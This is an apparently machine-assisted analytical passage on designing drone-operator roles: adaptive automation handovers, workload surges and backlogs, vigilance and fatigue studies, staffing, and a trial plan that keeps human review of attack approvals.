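Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested the handover with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Each completed four ten-minute sessions in the cockpit simulation that Ranes and colleagues had used. The team considered triggers based on noisy bodily signals technically infeasible for now, so the software calculated workload from the tasks active at each moment. When the workload score passed an upper limit, the software picked the task whose removal would lower the score most. When the score fell below a lower limit, the software picked a task to return to the aviator.

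In two of the sessions, the software only suggested each change, and the aviator decided. In the other two, it made the change itself, and the aviator could not cancel it. The simulation sometimes paused so the aviators could answer questions about what was going on.

| Measure | Aviator decides | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation, from 0 to 1 | .82–.85 | .57–.70 |
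| Perception of its current state, from 0 to 1 | .51–.60 | .62–.66 |
| Score on the communications task, out of 100 | 62–77 | 41–48 |
| NASA-TLX rating, out of 100 | 60–62 | 61–62 |

The ranges cover sessions with and without an extra panel that showed the workload score and its limits. Aviators understood the situation much better when they made the changes themselves. One question was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people remember a switch they pressed. A drone operator needs this knowledge because she may otherwise send a command to a drone that the planner is already moving, or leave alone a drone that nobody is controlling.

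Forced changes also failed to free the aviators' attention fully. They looked at the automated fuel task more when the software had taken it over than when they had handed it over themselves. However, choosing for themselves did not lower their workload ratings, and they did slightly worse on questions about the current state of the lights and gauges. Every session included adaptive automation, so the experiment cannot show how much relief it gave compared with having no adaptive automation.

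Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the extra panel raised workload, and they recommend hiding it by default. Their averages suggest the opposite. After the reversed scoring is undone, multitasking efficiency was .76 to .83 with the panel and .62 to .64 without it. Designers should therefore test a panel before removing it. The result on who decides is more reliable.

### Switching back and forth

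An adaptive system can also create work by repeatedly taking tasks from the operator and handing them back. Suppose the routes take 25% of the operator's time, and the planner takes them over when her utilisation passes 80%. At 85%, the takeover brings her down to 60%. If the software returns the routes as soon as she is below 80%, she goes back to 85% and the cycle repeats. Giolando and Adams warn that this "adaptation thrashing" can occur when late workload estimates combine with communication delays.

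The software can avoid this by returning the routes only when she is below 55%, because the 25 points they add will then keep her under 80%. In general, the gap between the two thresholds must be at least as large as the load being transferred. A minimum period of, say, two minutes also protects against brief dips.

Each change also takes attention. If the operator needs three seconds to read the announcement and 15 seconds to relearn the routes afterwards, one cycle takes 18 seconds of her time. The planner saves her 15 seconds a minute, so it has to keep the routes for 72 seconds before she gains any time overall. A shorter takeover can still help if the routes come back after the rush, because then only the three seconds of reading fall in the busy period. The software should therefore never return a task in the middle of a burst, even if her load drops for a moment.

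### Matching the method to the surge

If the operator knows that three drones will reach a village at 14:20, she can prepare for it. She can brief a colleague at 14:15 and give him the fourth drone, answer the questions from headquarters, and set up a play for the search. She can also slow one drone so that the three do not arrive together. With her agreement, the planner can take over the routes at 14:18 and keep them until the search is over. She then does all of the briefing and makes most of the decisions before the peak.

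A sudden surge leaves time only for measures that start at once and need no explanation:

| Method | Attention it costs at the start | Foreseeable surge | Sudden surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering by deadline | Almost none | Yes | Yes, always on |
| Holding back requests that can wait | Almost none | Yes | Yes, triggered by the number waiting |
| Hold play | About 5 seconds | Rarely needed | Yes, as the first command |
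| Automated routes | About 3 seconds | Yes, started early | Yes, if agreed before the mission |
| Transfer to a colleague | About 15 seconds | Yes, before the peak | Only if the surge is likely to last several minutes |

The operator and the designer should agree before the mission which tasks the software may take over without asking during a sudden surge. This gives the operator some control over the handover, and she knows what to expect when the software announces it. The list can include routes, camera pointing and fuel checks, but not the decision to attack, because an opponent could otherwise remove human approval by launching a burst of decoys.

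A simulator trial should include both kinds of surge and compare the adaptive system with one that leaves the same help on all the time. The designer should count missed requests during each surge and errors in the two minutes after each task returns to the operator. The designer should also pause the trial at random moments and ask the operator who or what is controlling each drone. If she often gets this wrong, a simpler system with fewer changes of control would be safer, even if it relieves her less.

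## Keeping the role sustainable over a shift

A role is sustainable if the operator can handle repeated surges in workload, deal with a failure during one, and recover before the next. Relief during one surge is not enough if the next arrives before she has recovered. An operator who manages all of this in a 20-minute trial may still fail in the sixth hour of a shift, because unfinished work, boredom and fatigue can build up.

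### Backlogs that averages hide

Suppose an operator takes 20 seconds to handle each request, so she can handle three a minute, but six a minute arrive for five minutes. She answers 15 of the 30 requests, and the other 15 are a five-minute backlog. If the load then falls to 40% of her capacity, she has 60% of her time for the backlog and needs about eight more minutes to clear it (5 ÷ 0.6). The five-minute surge therefore keeps her busy without a pause for more than 13 minutes.

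If one such surge occurs every hour and the load is 40% the rest of the time, she has 32 minutes of work an hour, an average utilisation of 53%. This is below the usual planning limit of 70 to 80%. But if she answers requests in order, every request that arrives during about 12 minutes of that hour waits more than 30 seconds.

With D as the length of the surge, p as the time pressure during it and q as the load afterwards:

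- Time to clear the backlog = D × (p − 1) ÷ (1 − q)

Small changes to the example make recovery much slower.

| Situation | Backlog after the surge | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Surge as described | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Load falls only to 70% afterwards | 5 minutes | 17 minutes |
| A drone fault takes five minutes of her time during the surge | 10 minutes | 17 minutes |
| She is tired and needs 24 seconds per request | 7 minutes | 13 minutes |

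If a surge starts every 15 minutes, she has ten minutes between surges, which is enough to clear the backlog only in the top row. In the other rows, she starts the next surge with old work still waiting.

### Four quiet hours

A low load between surges speeds up recovery, but long quiet periods cause other problems. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), Christin Hart analysed data from 30 people who each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours at MIT. The vehicles searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one new target became available each hour. Participants worked three to a room, with magazines, snacks and internet access.

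The required tasks took up only 1.87% of participants' time, but they kept themselves busy for 11.4% of it by ordering extra searches and revising schedules. The software prompted some of them to review the schedule every 10 minutes and others every 20 or 30, but the interval did not significantly affect how busy they were overall. Video recordings showed them attending only to the mission for 34% of the time, doing something else while watching it for 22%, and ignoring it for 44%. Their undivided attention declined over the first three hours.

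Busier participants did better at finding and destroying targets, but their vehicles tracked targets less well, probably because the new orders interrupted automation that worked best when left alone. An operator who creates work to stay awake may therefore disrupt drones that were working well without her.

The winner gave the mission her full attention 75% of the time. The runner-up spent about two hours debating politics with another participant but looked back at his screen about 42 times an hour. Hart concludes that distraction need not harm performance and can help people stay alert if they keep returning to the task.

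That strategy suited a mission in which little was urgent. Forty-two looks an hour is about one every 86 seconds, so if they were brief and evenly spaced, he would notice only about a third of requests within 30 seconds unless an alarm alerted him.

Hart also compared the results with those of an earlier experiment in which people had a moderate workload for ten minutes. The quiet mission produced both the best and the worst scores. More than a third of its participants destroyed every hostile target, which nobody did in the busier experiment, but five destroyed none. The comparison is uneven because the quiet mission had two hostile targets in four hours and the busier one had five in ten minutes. The wide spread still matters for a post that depends on one person, because a good average doesn't ensure that the operator on duty will perform well.

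### Watching for signals

Performance can decline quickly when the job is to notice small changes. In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (2020), Kelley, Hayes and colleagues had 22 US soldiers watch a map in a drone simulator and press a key when a symbol changed or a threat appeared. The soldiers worked for two hours at 4 events a minute and two hours at 19, with a 15-minute break between them.

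At the slower tempo, average accuracy was about 92% in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% for the rest of the two hours. At the faster tempo, it averaged about 91%. Each event needed only a keypress, so people at the slower tempo spent at most about a tenth of their time responding. Four 20-second attack requests a minute would overwhelm the operator in the valley, so the event rate alone is not enough to tell whether a post is quiet.

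The evidence that a faster tempo prevents the decline is less certain. The analysis that included both tempos found no significant effects on accuracy, and on a second day of testing, accuracy at the faster tempo was also highest in the first 15 minutes. The text contradicts the reported averages on which tempo had the quicker responses. The participants were not drone operators, and the groups that tested two remedies, an extra tracking task and a bright light, were too small to support a conclusion.

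### Sudden changes in load

A quiet watch may end with a surge, and the change itself could worsen the operator's performance. *Cognitive Workload and Workload Transitions Elicit Curvilinear Hemodynamics During Spatial Working Memory* reviews experiments in which people detected fewer signals after the event rate rose abruptly. Most found that performance suffered when load changed in either direction, and some found that it dropped more when load fell. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* calls the harm robust, but it cites what appear to be the same nine studies, so the two papers should not be counted as separate evidence.

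In an experiment by Pontiggia and colleagues using simulated cockpit tasks, people who had just finished a hard period did worse on easy work than people whose work had been easy throughout. Participants' NASA-TLX workload ratings showed no significant effect of the change in difficulty. This suggests that the minutes after a surge are a bad time for a handover or a complicated new order, even if the operator says she is fine.

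An experiment closer to the operator's job found the opposite. In a simulated drone command post, people responded faster and more accurately when their workload rose, gradually or suddenly, than when it stayed low or high throughout. The variety may have kept them alert, or the easier spells may have given them a rest. Designers can't assume that every change in workload is harmful, and should test the same surge after 40 quiet minutes and after 40 moderately busy ones.

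### Steady scores and hidden effort

An operator's scores can stay steady while her ability to cope declines. In the 1990s, the British psychologist Robert Hockey attributed this to the way people manage effort. When people notice they are falling short of a goal, they can try harder or lower the goal. People doing important work usually try harder to protect the main goal, but as a result they neglect side tasks, switch to simpler methods, become tense and feel tired afterwards. Once tired, they tend to prefer options that take less effort, even risky ones.

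Suppose the operator in the valley answers every attack request on time during three surges, but her response to routine radio checks slows from two seconds to three and then to five. In the fourth surge she cannot work any harder, and she begins to miss attack requests.

Queueing can make the collapse look even more sudden, because a small slowdown can push a supervisor's load past her capacity. If fatigue lengthens her handling time from 20 to 24 seconds, then at 2.6 requests a minute her load rises from 87% to 104% of capacity, and her backlog grows for as long as that tempo lasts.

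Hockey's account explains why scores can hold steady and then drop, but it doesn't predict when they will drop. A designer has to look for the strain directly, by repeating the same surge during a shift and comparing side-task performance, ratings and shortcuts each time.

### Fatigue and workload together

In *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue*, Kelley, Vogl and colleagues (2026) kept US Army helicopter pilots awake for 34 hours. Ten pilots completed the study. In each of four sessions, they flew an easy and a hard flight in a moving simulator and rated the workload of both with NASA-TLX.

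| Hours awake | Average rating, easy flight | Average rating, hard flight |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| 8–9 | 41.9 | 42.3 |
| 24–25 | 42.4 | 41.1 |
| 32–33 | 49.3 | 45.0 |

Pilots' workload ratings for the easy flights doubled, and by the end they were no lower than those for the hard flights. Effort ratings alone rose from 28 to 63 on the easy flights. This fits Hockey's account, in which tired people have to work harder to do the same job.

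Extra effort did not always protect performance. After 32 hours awake, pilots kept to the required airspeed less well than after eight on the easy flights, but better on the hard ones. Researchers saw pilots nodding off in the last session and suggest the easy flight may not have engaged them. A tired drone operator may similarly be at greater risk on a quiet watch than during a moderate rush.

Differences between the flights explain some of these changes. Pilots flew a different route in each session, and the team had not checked beforehand that the routes were equally hard. The largest rise in ratings came between the two sessions on the first day, before pilots had missed any sleep. Pilots made more errors on extra cockpit tasks after eight hours awake than after two, but not significantly more after 24, which would be strange if fatigue were the only cause.

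Bodily signals tracked fatigue better than workload. The team analysed these signals in five tasks, including the flights. Pupils narrowed with fatigue in all five, but workload changed any of the signals in only two. Because mental effort widens the pupil, an operator who is both tired and overloaded could have pupils of normal size, and adaptive automation that relied on pupil size might fail to help her.

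A night without sleep is also much harsher than an ordinary shift, so the study cannot show how many hours an operator can safely work. Eight pilots with usable sleep records slept for an average of 10.4 hours afterwards, but the team did not test their performance again, so the study does not show how long an operator needs to recover either.

### Drone crews in Ukraine

According to the Swedish Defence University's *Open seminar* (2026), Olga Matveieva and Vasil Navumau interviewed twelve Ukrainian drone operators serving in active combat. Most of the operators' work was maintenance, repair and coordination, using a changing mix of military, commercial and donated equipment. The whole system worked less well when operators were exhausted and became reliable again after they had rotated out and recovered.

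These interviews suggest that a limit on console time alone would leave out much of the work. An operator who spends four hours at the screen and six repairing drones has worked ten hours, and she carries the fatigue from all ten into her next watch. Twelve interviews cannot establish how common this problem is or how much rest crews need.

There is still no representative study of the mental health of Ukrainian FPV crews, according to the lawyer and reserve officer Valentyn Kovalskyi in *Синдром розірваного неба* ("Torn Sky Syndrome"; ZN.ua, August 2026). These crews fly small drones by live video, far from the enemy, but they watch deaths on screen. Without such a study, designers can't derive a safe shift length from the war. The pace of deployments over weeks and months matters too, because a crew that never fully recovers between rotations starts each shift already fatigued.

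### Relief and staffing

A relief operator can stop a backlog from growing only if he arrives quickly. Suppose that in the surge at twice the operator's capacity, he starts taking half of the requests after two minutes. The backlog then stays at two minutes of work until the load falls to 40%, and the pair clear it in just over a minute. If he takes five minutes to arrive, the surge is already over and he can only help clear the backlog.

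The relief operator has to stay close and know roughly what the drones are doing, so he is not fully resting. If a schedule counts the same person as both the relief operator and the one on a break, either the post has no relief or that person gets no break.

Suppose a unit runs two consoles around the clock, with one operator at each supervising three drones. Four people per shift would let two work at the consoles while one stands by and one rests. With eight-hour shifts, which Kelley and colleagues' 2020 study describes as common in drone operations, the unit needs 12 people a day. If each person works five days in seven, it needs 17 people, or almost three per drone, before allowing for illness, leave and training. A planner who counted only the operators at the consoles would hire nine.

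Rotating people between these positions limits how long each one watches at a stretch, but every change requires a handover. If the outgoing and incoming operators overlap for five minutes, the console is in handover for a sixth of the time with 30-minute stints and a twelfth with 60-minute stints. Very short stints could therefore reduce lapses of attention but cause more mistakes about what a drone was doing.

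### An illustrative role specification

This specification is for the operator with three drones that need her approval to attack. The numbers are starting points for a trial, and the last column shows how much support each one has.

| Line | Illustrative limit | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Peak utilisation | In the busiest planned five minutes, all work takes at most 70% of her time, and urgent requests at most 29% | Convention and some evidence for 70%; a queue calculation for 29% |
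| Decisions reviewed before the deadline | She starts on at least 90% of attack requests within 30 seconds, and finishes her review before approving any | Judgement |
| Workload ratings | She rates the same surge at most 10 points higher late in the shift than early on | Limited evidence for tracking the change; judgement for 10 points |
| Failure recovery | If the route planner fails during a surge, every drone is safe within two minutes and the backlog is gone before the next surge | Evidence that taking over is hard; judgement for the times |
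| Time on position | At most 60 minutes, with a change of task after 30 | Evidence of decline within 30 minutes on a monotonous watch; judgement for both limits |
| Relief operator | He is taking requests within two minutes of a call | The backlog calculation and judgement |
| Handover | It lasts five minutes, never starts during a surge, and ends when the newcomer can state each drone's task, fuel and pending requests | Judgement |
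| Practice at manual control | Each month she handles a simulated surge with the planner switched off, and repeats it until she meets the standard | Judgement |

The 29% limit works only if the operator sets routine work aside whenever an urgent request arrives. If she is busy 70% of the time and always finishes the routine task first, about a quarter of urgent requests wait more than 30 seconds.

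An opponent can push the workload above any planned peak, so the trial also needs a surge at twice the operator's capacity. During the surge, she may use the hold play, let the software delay routine requests and call the relief operator. Attack requests may expire, but she must not approve one without a full review.

Operators' workload ratings should be checked against their behaviour. *Measuring aviator workload using EEG* warns that experts may play down their workload when admitting difficulty could have consequences for them. An operator who fears losing her post has a reason to rate the late surge the same as the early one, even if she found it harder. The designer should keep individual ratings from commanders and treat slower radio checks as a warning even when the ratings stay level.

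Manual practice here means choosing routes and drones without the planner, not flying by hand. In *Cognitive Load-Based Curriculum Adaption in Human-Machine Teaming Training Scenarios*, McConville, Marcus and colleagues (2025) propose adjusting the difficulty of each new scenario to the trainee's performance, ratings and bodily signals, so that she is neither bored nor overwhelmed. They also argue that courses should fix the standard and let the training time vary. That supports repeating the exercise until she passes, but it doesn't show that monthly practice is frequent enough.

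### Testing the whole shift

The trial should last a full shift and include surges of equal size near the beginning, middle and end, separated by quiet periods. One surge should include a planner failure. Operators should not know when the surges will come, and the failure should occur at different times for different operators. The designer needs several versions of the surge, used in a different order for each operator, so that poor performance on a harder version is not mistaken for fatigue.

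One shift will not produce enough requests to check the 90% limit. If an operator starts on 27 of 30 requests in time, the true rate could plausibly be from 73% to 98%. With 270 out of 300, the range narrows to about 86% to 93%, though it is wider if a few operators cause most of the delays. The designer should therefore combine several operators' results but also look at each person's. The trial should also be repeated after several consecutive working days.

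If operators fail even the early surge, they need fewer drones, fewer requests or longer deadlines. If they handle the early surge but fail the late one, the designer should first try shorter stints or an extra person on the shift. If they fail mainly after quiet periods, more rest may not help, and they may need useful work between surges, such as checking the software's recent labels. If they handle everything except the planner failure, the designer should improve the failure alarm and manual controls, and give operators more practice before the next trial.
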